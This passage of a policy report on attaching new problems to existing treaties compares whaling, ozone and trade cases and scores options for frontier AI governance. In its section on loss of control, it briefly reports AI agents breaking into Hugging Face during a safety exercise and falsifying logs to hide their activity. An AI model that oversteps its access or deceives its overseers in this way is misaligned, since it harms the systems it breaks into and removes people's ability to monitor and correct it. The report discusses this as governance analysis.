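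Andresen thought that states opposed to all whaling should negotiate a new convention against it. They had a good practical reason not to, since the whalers would have stayed out, as the military powers stayed out of the ban on landmines. Inside the old Commission, the majority could at least make the whalers find an excuse to continue. Staying in it also gave the United States a conservation agreement to enforce, and American pressure probably did more to stop Japan's commercial hunt than the vote itself.

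A government that wants to attach a new problem to an existing treaty can check for this danger by asking how much of the treaty's old work would remain if the new task succeeded completely. If none would, the plan would replace the treaty's purpose, and the government should expect members who depend on the old purpose to object, look for loopholes or leave. It should also find out which countries are free to join before the next vote, because new members can change the result. In 1975 a Norwegian official could have counted the 15 members and correctly concluded that a ban had no chance with that membership.

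## Combining the conditions into one judgement

By this stage a government has separate answers about control points, substitutes, membership, bargains, legal routes and losses to the host regime. These answers are rarely all favourable or all unfavourable, and a favourable one doesn't always make up for an unfavourable one.

Two conditions are essential. The host needs a usable control point, because otherwise nobody can apply the rule. There must also be no government with a *determined veto*, meaning one that can keep the rule from applying to much of the harm and is unlikely to be swayed by anything the others would offer. Such a government can block the text under a consensus rule, or exempt itself where states can opt out.

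The other conditions are supporting ones. An attachment needs enough support in total, but it can do without any one kind because the conditions can replace one another. A cheap substitute reduces the need for money, money can pay for an expensive substitute, and a concession on another subject may win over a government that wants neither.

### Why a points total misleads

Suppose a ministry gives three proposals between 0 and 2 points on each of five conditions.

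| Proposal | Control point | No determined veto | Substitutes | Money | Linked bargain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Proposal C comes last, although it is the only one that could work. Nobody could apply A's rule, and one government would block B.

Giving the essential conditions more weight helps only if the weight is very large. If each essential condition has weight *w*, a proposal that fails one of them and gets full marks on the rest scores 2*w* + 6. A proposal that passes both but scores zero on the supporting conditions gets 4*w*, which is higher only when *w* is above 3. Adding a fourth supporting condition would raise this threshold to 4. Weights this large work as a pass-or-fail test, so it is simpler to apply that test explicitly.

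Averages mislead in the same way when the answers are uncertain. If a control point is 90 per cent likely to work but there is only a 30 per cent chance that no government will block the rule, the attachment has at most a 30 per cent chance of success, even though the two figures average 60 per cent.

Failing an essential condition rules out a proposal only in its present form. A different legal route may remove a veto, and a narrower proposal may have a control point that the broad one lacks, as a rule for acid plants would. If a proposal passes, the government still has to subtract the likely losses to the host from the expected benefit and compare the result with its other options. Suppose an attachment has a 60 per cent chance of a benefit worth 10 and causes the host a loss of 2. Its expected value is 4. A new treaty with a 40 per cent chance of a benefit worth 15, at a cost of 3, has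 an expected value of 3.

### Ten cases compared

| Guest problem | Usable control point | Determined veto | Substitutes | Money or bargain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFCs | Yes: factories and borders | No: all agreed after seven years | Yes: for many uses | Yes: the Multilateral Fund | In force for 176 of 198 parties |
| Nitrous oxide | No: comes mostly from soils | Likely: farming states object | Partly: better use of fertiliser | Weak: Fund already stretched | Request withdrawn |
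| Methyl bromide | Yes: factories and borders | No: exemptions eased objections | Partly: varied by crop | Partly: exemptions and later deadlines | Mostly phased out; trade use exempt |
| Plastic waste | Yes: consent before shipment | No: Canada dropped its objection | Partly: clean, sorted plastic | Little: reused an existing procedure | In force since 2021 |
| Ocean fertilisation | Partly: ships can change flag | No: but most parties stay silent | Partly: other ways to store carbon | None: joining brings little benefit | Adopted, not in force |
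| Autonomous weapons | Weak: the difference may be software | Yes: Russia and the United States | Partly: weapons that people steer | None apparent | No binding rule |
| Intellectual property | Yes: patent offices and courts | No: opponents took the package | Few: patients paid more | Yes: textiles and market access | In force across the WTO |
| Labour standards | Yes: factory inspections | Likely: low-wage exporters refused | Few: compliance raises costs | None: no comparable offer | Left to the ILO |
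| Whale conservation | Yes: a few whaling fleets | Partly: whalers could opt out | Yes: little demand for whale meat | Weak: American pressure | Ban misses today's commercial whalers |
| Mercury (declined) | Partly: trade, but not small mines | Likely: consensus rule, binding rules opposed | Partly: mercury-free products | Partly: shared finance and reporting | Separate treaty |

HFCs, methyl bromide, plastic waste and intellectual property met both essential conditions, and all four rules are in force. Nitrous oxide, autonomous weapons, labour standards and mercury failed at least one, or probably did, and none led to a binding rule in the proposed host. Ocean fertilisation and whale conservation fall in between, because the parties adopted a rule in each case but it doesn't bind many of the states it needs to cover.

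The four successful attachments had different kinds of support. Intellectual property had a large bargain, plastic waste had a ready-made procedure, and methyl bromide had exemptions. No supporting condition was fully present in all four cases, as one would expect if the conditions can replace one another.

Labour standards fit the pattern less well. Nobody made the low-wage exporters a good offer in 1996, so we don't know whether they would have refused one, and Cambodia later accepted one. The attachment may have failed for lack of a bargain, not because of a determined veto. A failed attachment is also weak evidence that states can't regulate the problem. After the attempt to attach mercury to an existing treaty failed, states regulated it in a separate one.

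### Evidence from larger collections of regimes

Two research projects have studied many more cases to explain why some environmental regimes work better than others. Miles and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental regime effectiveness*, studied 14 regimes and expected success to depend on how hard the problem is and how capable the regime is. A problem is hard if people understand it poorly or it is *malign*, meaning that states' interests conflict sharply. A regime's capacity depends on its institutions, the distribution of power among its members and the skill of its leaders.

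The other project, the International Regimes Database, covers 23 environmental regimes up to 1998. Forty-six experts known for their work on those regimes coded the data, according to the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database* page.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) compared the two projects in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*. To get enough cases for statistics, both projects had divided regimes into parts and into periods before and after major changes. Miles and colleagues obtained 44 cases, of which 37 were usable, and their own team scored them from case studies. The database has 92 elements. Two experts independently coded 80 of them and one expert coded the other 12, which gives 172 codings.

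The projects also measured success differently. Miles and colleagues compared what happened both with what would have happened without the regime and with the best result the states could jointly have reached. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, writes this measure as

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

where AP is actual performance, NR is the expected result with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum. If states would have dumped 100 tonnes of waste without a regime, could at best have cut this to 40, and in fact dumped 70, then E = (70 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.5. The database has no such ideal. Its coders recorded how far a problem improved, then judged separately how much the regime had contributed.

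Young reports that, by these standards, the regime changed behaviour in half of the 37 cases in the Miles study and played a significant part in solving the problem in 35 per cent. In the database, the regime had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the instances where a problem had improved.

In the Miles study, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1, or about 95 per cent, for a capable regime with a well-understood problem that wasn't malign. They were 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent, for a weak regime with a malign and poorly understood problem.

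Neither project was built to test attachment. Breitmeier and colleagues compare no variable that measures whether a regime has a control point or whether users have a substitute. Of the ten cases in the table, the database covers only methyl bromide and whale conservation. In *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol*, Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues (1996) did tell coders to mark a significant expansion in a regime's scope as a "watershed" and to answer questions separately for the years before and after it. A researcher could look for attachments in those entries, but would have to sort them by hand, because the category also includes regimes that only tightened existing rules.

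The two projects can therefore tell us more about how conditions combine than about which conditions to choose. They give some support to the distinction between essential and supporting conditions:

- Conflicting interests did only moderate harm by themselves in the Miles data. Combined with poor understanding of the problem, they were "lethal".
- A demanding voting rule and powerful opponents could each do much to make a regime ineffective. Where one was present, adding the other made little difference, so a single obstacle could be enough.
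- Majority voting seemed to help mainly where the states that wanted action also had the power to carry it through.
- Regimes reached good results through several different combinations of conditions.

An additive score would miss the first three results. The last is consistent with treating support of different kinds as exchangeable.

The studies also suggest that good knowledge of the problem is a third essential condition. It was part of every combination of conditions that led to success in the database, and of all but one in the Miles data. The question about control points partly covers knowledge, because nobody can choose what to count without knowing what causes the harm. A scorer should still ask about knowledge separately when experts disagree about the cause.

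Regimes with detailed and demanding rules did better in the database, but those with legally binding rules contributed less to improving the problem. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that states may hesitate to make demanding rules binding, but the data only weakly support this explanation.

Their models also missed every case in which a regime became less effective, though they predicted many of the improvements within regimes. They are therefore almost no help to a government that wants to know whether a new task will damage the host regime.

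Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, are more pessimistic. They reviewed 224 studies, pooled the results of the better 82, and found exceptions mainly in trade and finance and in treaties with enforcement mechanisms. TRIPS's success in binding its members fits that result. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. The regime projects relied on experts' judgements of what would have happened without a regime, and Young notes that political scientists who study single regimes tend to be more positive about them than economists are.

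### Reasons to distrust the pattern

Ten cases is a small sample, and three of them come from the ozone regime. Someone choosing four of the ten at random would have a 1 in 210 chance of picking exactly the four full successes. Identifying those four means little when the scorer already knows the results, though it would be impressive in a forecast.

The score for a determined veto is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because scorers may be tempted to call an objection determined only after the talks have failed. In 2013, after four years without agreement on HFCs, a scorer could easily have decided that the opponents would never give way, but they did in 2016.

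Successes are also easier to find than proposals that ministries dropped. Mercury is unusual among the failures because UNEP published a detailed comparison of the options. If many forgotten proposals had good control points and no determined opponents, the two conditions would look much less reliable than they do in the table. The missing rule for acid plants may be one such case.

The conditions also tend to occur together. Products made in only a few factories often have both a control point and a substitute, which makes a veto less likely. HFCs had all these advantages, so their success can't show how much each one mattered. The two research projects have a similar problem. Some of their combinations rest on only two or three cases, and most elements appear twice in the 172 codings, so the codings aren't all independent observations.

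Scholars also disagree about whether a regime has succeeded. Miles and colleagues rate the ozone regime effective and the whaling regime ineffective, but Hurd calls the whaling regime a great success. Anyone who scores the conditions should therefore say which of the four tests of success the scores are meant to predict.

### Scoring a new case

A ministry can reduce some of these problems by writing its scores down before the negotiations.

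1. Agree on the criteria before collecting evidence. Name the problem, the host, the proposed rule and the legal route, and list the five or six states whose conduct matters most. Define "yes", "partly" and "no" for each condition, and decide what will count as success and by what date. The database's coders likewise had to agree on the problem, the regime's boundaries and the main actors before they started.

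2. Use two scorers who work separately, at least one of whom has no stake in the proposal. Even specialists disagree. Where the two research projects scored the distribution of power differently for the same regimes, the database gave the states that wanted action a stronger position about 70 per cent of the time. The scorers should record a disagreement and explain it, because averaging a "yes" and a "no" into "partly" would conceal it.

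3. Apply the essential conditions first. A "no" sends the proposal back for a narrower scope, another route or another host. A "partly" is a warning that the parties may adopt a rule that reaches little of the harm. Only proposals that pass go on to a comparison of support, losses to the host and alternatives.

4. Give each score a reason, a level of confidence and a note of what would change it, as in the examples below.

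| Score | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|
| No control point for nitrous oxide from soil | A way to estimate each farm's emissions from records that inspectors can check |
| A government holds a determined veto | It accepts a similar duty elsewhere, or names a price for its consent |
| A substitute exists | The main users test it and find that it fails or costs too much |
| The host can afford the new task | Donors pay less than they promised, or deadlines for the older work begin to slip |

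5. Set a date for scoring the case again, and keep the old scores so that later readers can see which ones were wrong. Scorers can practise on an old proposal whose outcome they don't know, using only documents written before governments decided.

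## Applying the conditions to frontier AI

A company makes a frontier AI system by running an enormous number of calculations on text and other data. The product is a file of numbers called the *weights*, and anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the system. A treaty could limit the calculations, the release of the weights, or what people do with the system. The right choice depends on which harm governments want to prevent.

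### Three guest problems

*Loss of control* means that a system acts outside the limits people set and they can't stop it in time. Something close to this happened in July 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity.

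*Help with attacks* is a different problem because the system does what its user wants. Someone might ask it how to make a nerve agent, grow a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's computers. Better control over AI systems would not solve this, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey an attacker.

*Military use* is a government's own choice, and governments usually keep the details secret. The United States and China have discussed military AI directly, outside the long talks on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives the American account of a meeting on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes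 the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi saying that both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's version is closer to a rule than the Chinese one, which states a general aim.

Many other harms can stay out of the treaty. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that existing human rights and product liability law can deal with biased or unsafe AI products. He thinks the world lacks both red lines for AI that people could not control or contain and rules for tracing what a system does back to a person, company or state.

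Three specific proposals are worth scoring:

- *The training limit.* An existing inspectorate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would enforce a binding limit on training the most capable systems until they pass agreed tests.
- *The chemical weapons rule.* Members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, would decide that developers must test their systems for help with chemical weapons, and block it.
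- *The alert agreement.* The United States and China would sign a new agreement to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which other states could join later.

### What a treaty could count

For loss of control, training is the most attractive control point because a rule there applies before a dangerous system exists. Inspectors would count *training compute*, the total number of operations that chips perform to produce a model. Suppose 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

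100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

The European Union's AI Act already uses this kind of count. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares advanced chips with nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, come from a few suppliers and exist in quantities that inspectors can count. But a kilogram of plutonium stays equally dangerous from year to year, while the same amount of compute will produce a more capable model as training methods improve. If a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today and developers halve that amount every year, a limit of 2 × 10^26 will block it now but allow it in a year. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more harmless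 models. A count of compute would therefore track harm only loosely, as fertiliser records do.

Counting chips also does not show who is using them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules cover data centres in other countries, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. An inspector in such a data centre could count the machines and read the electricity meter, but would need the operator's records to tell whether a customer was training a model or running one.

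A rule that applies when a model is released would work much better for the problem of models helping people carry out attacks, because the developer could test the model and add safeguards before the public used it. But such a rule would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. It also works only once for an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, because users can then remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

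| Control point | What inspectors could check | Problem it suits best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips, electricity, number of operations | Loss of control | More efficient methods, rented chips |
| Release | Test results and safeguards | Help with attacks | Accidents during development, altered copies |
| Use | Customer accounts, reported incidents | Help with attacks | Private machines, secret military systems |

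Measuring what a model can do has become harder. A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI declared the hardest part of its FrontierMath test saturated in September. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it calls its results above 16 hours unreliable.

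If a model fails a saturated test, inspectors can be fairly confident that it lacks the skill, but when every leading model passes, a limit based on the score no longer separates the more dangerous ones. This matters for Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews. He proposes regulating capabilities because most AI techniques have both good and bad uses and don't correspond to particular harms. His reasoning is sound, but in 2026 governments can measure chips more reliably than capabilities.

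They can also check whether a developer carried out agreed tests, and count incidents if companies have to report them. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would first need national reporting systems and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

All three proposals therefore score "partly" on the control point. The training limit would score higher if a test could reliably predict dangerous behaviour, or if chips kept a tamper-proof record of their computations. Military use would score lower than all three, because its control point is inside armed forces that do not admit inspectors.

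**Knowledge of the cause** also scores "partly", since experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control is and what would cause it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific agreement, modeled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the ozone regime's scientific panel. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos, reports two objections. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international assessments, and climate scientists can use rich public data, while researchers on digital technology often can't get data from companies. A commission with a right to company data would be the most useful improvement on this condition.

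### What users would give up

For most present uses, a slightly weaker model is a fair substitute for a frontier one. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital 1,000 hours of paperwork a month and the next model would save 1,100. If a rule delayed the next model by six months, the hospital would still save 6,000 hours over that time and would miss out on another 600. Narrow systems built for one task, such as reading scans, can also replace a general model in some jobs. Users would give up more in research, where the hardest problems may need the strongest model, and in defence against cyberattacks if the attackers had a better model.

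Refrigerator makers could switch to a new chemical because they only needed something that cooled food. AI developers and governments have no such substitute, because many of them want to be ahead of their rivals, and a weaker model can't give them the lead. A limit that bound everyone equally would hurt less, since it would roughly preserve each competitor's relative position, but that would help the leader more than those behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would therefore require China to stop trying to catch up, and the United States to trust that China had stopped.

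The training limit scores "partly" on substitutes. The score would rise if a developer produced equally capable systems that were demonstrably safer, because that company would then have the same reason DuPont had to want limits on its competitors' products. The chemical weapons rule scores "yes", since a model that refuses to help with nerve agents is just as useful to almost every customer. The alert agreement doesn't take any product away from anyone.

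### Few producers, and many copies

Few companies develop frontier AI. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) develop leading models, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs chips. China also has several strong developers.

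Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations or of agencies such as the IAEA, so a rule adopted by one of these bodies would not automatically apply to the most important factories. The IAEA works around this problem for nuclear power by inspecting Taiwan's plants under older agreements that involve the United States.

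The United States has begun to organise chip supply among friendly countries. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes a 15 November declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The declaration's ten signatories include Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, but not China, Taiwan or the Netherlands.

Open-weight models weaken the advantage of having few developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the frontier. If the leading companies agreed to hold back a dangerous capability for a year, and open-weight developers outside the agreement reached it after four months, the agreement would protect the public for only those four months. The lag is an average for general ability, so it may be shorter or longer for a particular skill such as designing toxins. It could also grow if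 open-weight developers had been learning from the leading models' answers and those models stopped improving.

The rating for the number of producers is therefore "partly" for both the training limit and the chemical weapons rule. It would rise if the main open-weight developers committed to the same tests, and fall if the lag shortened or a second complete chip industry emerged. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own supply, although he thinks China is many years behind.

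### What Washington and Beijing would accept

The United States and China both belong to the IAEA, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Either can block a decision under the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties work by consensus, but neither can do so alone in the OPCW when its members decide by a two-thirds vote. The voting rule matters less than usual for frontier AI because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If either government stayed out of a training limit, the limit would miss much of the problem, however many other states voted for it.

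President Trump opposes such limits. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow any regulation that controlled or stifled the technology. He called it "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Bessent also argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees that lead as protection is unlikely to trade it away.

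The same government has agreed to narrower cooperation. At their September summit, Trump and Xi approved what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also includes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He warned in the same speech that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

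Specialists disagree about how far this can go. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. Triolo thinks an alert channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protected the sensitive information it carried. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel limited to such cases could work without either side revealing how capable its systems are.

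**Support from developers.** Some companies want governments to go further. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported that month in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

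DuPont's change of position on CFCs shows why such statements matter. But DuPont risked little by giving up CFCs, while frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI. That makes their statements more striking, but their support may weaken once a rule costs them a great deal. They may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. Outside auditors could test this under the voluntary accord by checking whether the companies that signed it behave differently from those that didn't.

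Based on the evidence as of November 2026, the training limit faces a determined veto from Washington. It might also face one from Beijing, which has not said how it would respond to a limit that kept it in second place. There would be reason to score this again if the American president changed, if people clearly traced a disaster to an AI system, or if the United States said what it would want in return. The alert agreement faces no such veto, because both leaders have accepted the idea.

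**A bargain.** The September understanding on AI was one of eight points, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, so the United States and China have already made AI part of a wider package. Access to advanced chips looks like the natural next concession to China, but the United States tightened its limits on them three days before the November meeting. That access also becomes less valuable to China as it learns to make its own chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and chip controls.

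Other states would also want something in return. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would share the cost of a large computing centre. Access to its models could reward states that accepted limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions Robinson's proposal for a new AI agency and a "Grand Bargain", which calls for Washington and Beijing to start talks immediately so that a first version could exist by 2028. Neither idea would compensate a government that fears losing the lead, so the bargain condition for a training limit scores "no" for now. A firm offer of chips or computing time in exchange for inspections would change that.

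### Four possible hosts

The training limit would be a large job for any existing body.

| Body | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its inspectors are used to counting a scarce material with civilian and military uses | States with recognised nuclear arsenals, including the US and China, accept its inspections only by choice |
| OPCW | Its inspectors check chemical plants and dual-use chemicals | It has no established way to inspect an AI model |
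| Biological Weapons Convention | It bans biological weapons whatever technology helped to make them | It has no inspectorate |
| ITU | It has 194 members, including the US and China | It sets technical standards but can't stop a company from training or releasing a model |

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from how the IAEA combines strict inspections with technical help. Most writers who call for an "IAEA for AI" mean a new agency that copies the old one. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, including such an agency and a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments can learn some useful lessons from the IAEA's design, but a new agency would start with none of its inspectors, laboratories or members, which are the main reasons to attach AI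 to an existing regime.

Attaching AI to the IAEA itself would require amending the agency's statute, which covers atomic energy. Two-thirds of the members at a conference must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all members must then formally accept it. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but in 2025 it still hadn't entered into force. Even with an amended statute, the agency would depend on others for enforcement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that governments control nuclear exports, often through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that control over chips would likewise depend on states acting together outside the agency's mandate.

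The agency would also risk its existing work. It would need computer specialists, whom AI companies pay far more than a UN body can. Quarrels over American and Chinese data centres could also spread to inspections of nuclear plants. The training limit therefore scores "no" on both the legal route and the burden on the host. If the limit had its own budget and its own treaty, which the agency only served, both scores would improve.

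The ITU shows what a near-universal body can agree on quickly. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that 179 states reached consensus at the ITU's Doha conference in November 2026 on secure and compatible AI systems, international standards, and skills for developing countries. These tasks resemble the ITU's existing work and take nothing away from any member. The ITU's timetable is less suited to frontier AI. The conference meets every four years and its plans run to 2031, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026), and developers will have replaced today's models many times by then.

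A larger role for the ITU could also reopen an old dispute. In 2012 its members divided over a revised telecommunications treaty, partly because some feared that the treaty would extend the ITU's authority to the internet. Eighty-nine states signed it at the end of the conference and 55, including the United States, did not. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the Doha announcement left questions about the ITU's role in internet governance unresolved.

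### Attaching one part

Governments could address AI's chemical weapons risk separately from its other risks, much as they could address acid plants separately from other sources of nitrous oxide. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids its members to help anyone, in any way, to make or use chemical weapons, and requires them to apply its bans to people on their territory through national law. Members could therefore decide that preventing such help includes testing AI systems that could give it. This reading stays close to the Convention's purpose, and no state would have to ratify anything new. States would still need national laws to bind companies, and a government that dislikes AI regulation could say that its existing laws were enough.

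*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the OPCW and a UN working group on biological risk could share information, develop common tests, publish guidance on safeguards and bring together experts from their member countries. This practical work could begin while governments argue about a binding duty. The OPCW has already hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety.

Testing whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent requires questions and correct answers, and a shared collection of those would help an attacker. The OPCW's members include Syria, which the OPCW's own investigators blamed for chemical attacks, so the organisation would have to keep the details within a small group and give the other members only the results. Some members would object, so the cost to the host scores "partly". A successful trial with a few laboratories would improve that score.

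The larger danger in this area is probably biological, because a disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW's technical staff. Chemical weapons are therefore the part of the AI problem with the best existing regime, even though a rule on biological weapons is probably needed more. Governments can also reduce the biological risk without regulating AI, because an attacker who has learned how to make a pathogen still needs equipment and genetic material. Checks on companies that sell made-to-order DNA would work whether the instructions came from a model or a textbook.

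Cyberattacks have no comparable host or physical bottleneck. Cihon, Maas and Kemp noted in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that states with a technological advantage had broadly opposed a convention on cyberwarfare. In mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that worry about the newest models' cyber abilities was beginning to change governments' calculations, so the score for cyberattacks may be the first to go out of date.

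### An existing institution or a new one

The alert agreement has a close precedent in nuclear safety. On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It took effect a month later. The convention gave the job of relaying warnings to the IAEA, which already had the staff. States can thus create new law without a new institution. AI would be harder because a company may be the only witness to what its system did, whereas instruments can detect radiation that crosses a border.

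Speed is the best argument for using existing institutions. Chesterman recalls that when states discussed AI at a United Nations summit in 2024, they were unwilling to create an ambitious new structure and lacked the money for one. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions, based on seven models, from scientific panels to enforcement agencies. They focused on new institutions because these might better suit the novelty and stakes of advanced AI. Yet they warn that states have increasingly extended or adapted existing rules and organisations, and that American policy has moved towards non-binding agreements.

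Large new agreements can be slow, according to Cihon and colleagues. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut, while 125 parties later took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect particular trouble when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

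These figures are also a reason not to ask 190 members of an old organisation to adopt a demanding rule. Governments working through an existing body still have to agree on the rule itself, as the long talks before Kigali showed.

Supporters of a new body also argue that a single strong institution can reduce duplicated work, make participation affordable for poorer countries and influence other organisations, as the WTO has done in environmental policy. Cihon and colleagues cite the long conflict between the ozone and climate treaties over HFCs as an example of what can happen without one. They add that many existing bodies that do some AI work have incomplete membership and weak enforcement, and were founded for purposes unrelated to AI.

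Cihon and colleagues also explain how a central institution can fail. It may be slow to adapt, companies may find one body easier to influence than many, and a public failure could discredit better plans. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than none, and suggest watching whether the existing institutions conflict, cooperate and fill gaps.

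Their paper asks whether governance should be centralised, which is a slightly different question from whether to use an old institution or a new one, because an old institution can also become the central one. The danger of centralising applies equally to a new AI agency and to an IAEA that took on all of AI governance. Assigning the OPCW the problem of AI that helps people make chemical weapons avoids this danger, since a failure there would leave other efforts intact.

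On their criteria, the signs in 2026 are mixed. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen instruments and institutions and describes a new organisation, proposed by China, as the first to establish a second major centre of AI governance. The United States is building its supply-chain group without China. These could become rival camps, each with rules that suit its leader, although the two governments are still discussing incidents. The largest gap is that no institution has a binding rule on loss of control.

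*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several proposals would combine functions from different institutions instead of copying one. This approach is more convincing because the three problems have different control points and different opponents. Governments could attach the problem of AI helping people make chemical weapons to the OPCW, leave standards and training to the ITU, and write a short new agreement on incidents. The objection is that this leaves the most serious danger until last. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions have needed a crisis, and a crisis caused by an uncontrollable system might be too large to learn from. That risk doesn't make a training limit any easier to adopt today, but it is a good reason to design one and practise its inspections now, so that a draft exists if governments change their minds.

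### The scorecard

In the table, "yes" always means that the condition favours the proposal. The word in brackets gives the level of confidence in the score. "High" means that only a major event would change the score, "medium" means that a new policy or a better test could change it, and "low" means that two informed people might already disagree about it.

| Condition | Training limit in the IAEA | Chemical weapons rule in the OPCW | New alert agreement |
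|---|---|---|---|
| Usable control point (essential) | Partly (medium) | Partly (medium) | Partly (medium) |
| No determined veto (essential) | No (high) | Partly (low) | Yes (medium) |
| Knowledge of the cause | Partly (medium) | Yes (medium) | Partly (low) |
| Substitutes | Partly (low) | Yes (high) | Not needed (high) |
| Few producers | Partly (medium) | Partly (medium) | Yes (medium) |
| Money or bargain | No (medium) | Partly (low) | Partly (medium) |
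| Simple legal route | No (high) | Yes (medium) | Yes (high) |
| Low cost to the host | No (medium) | Partly (low) | No host needed (high) |

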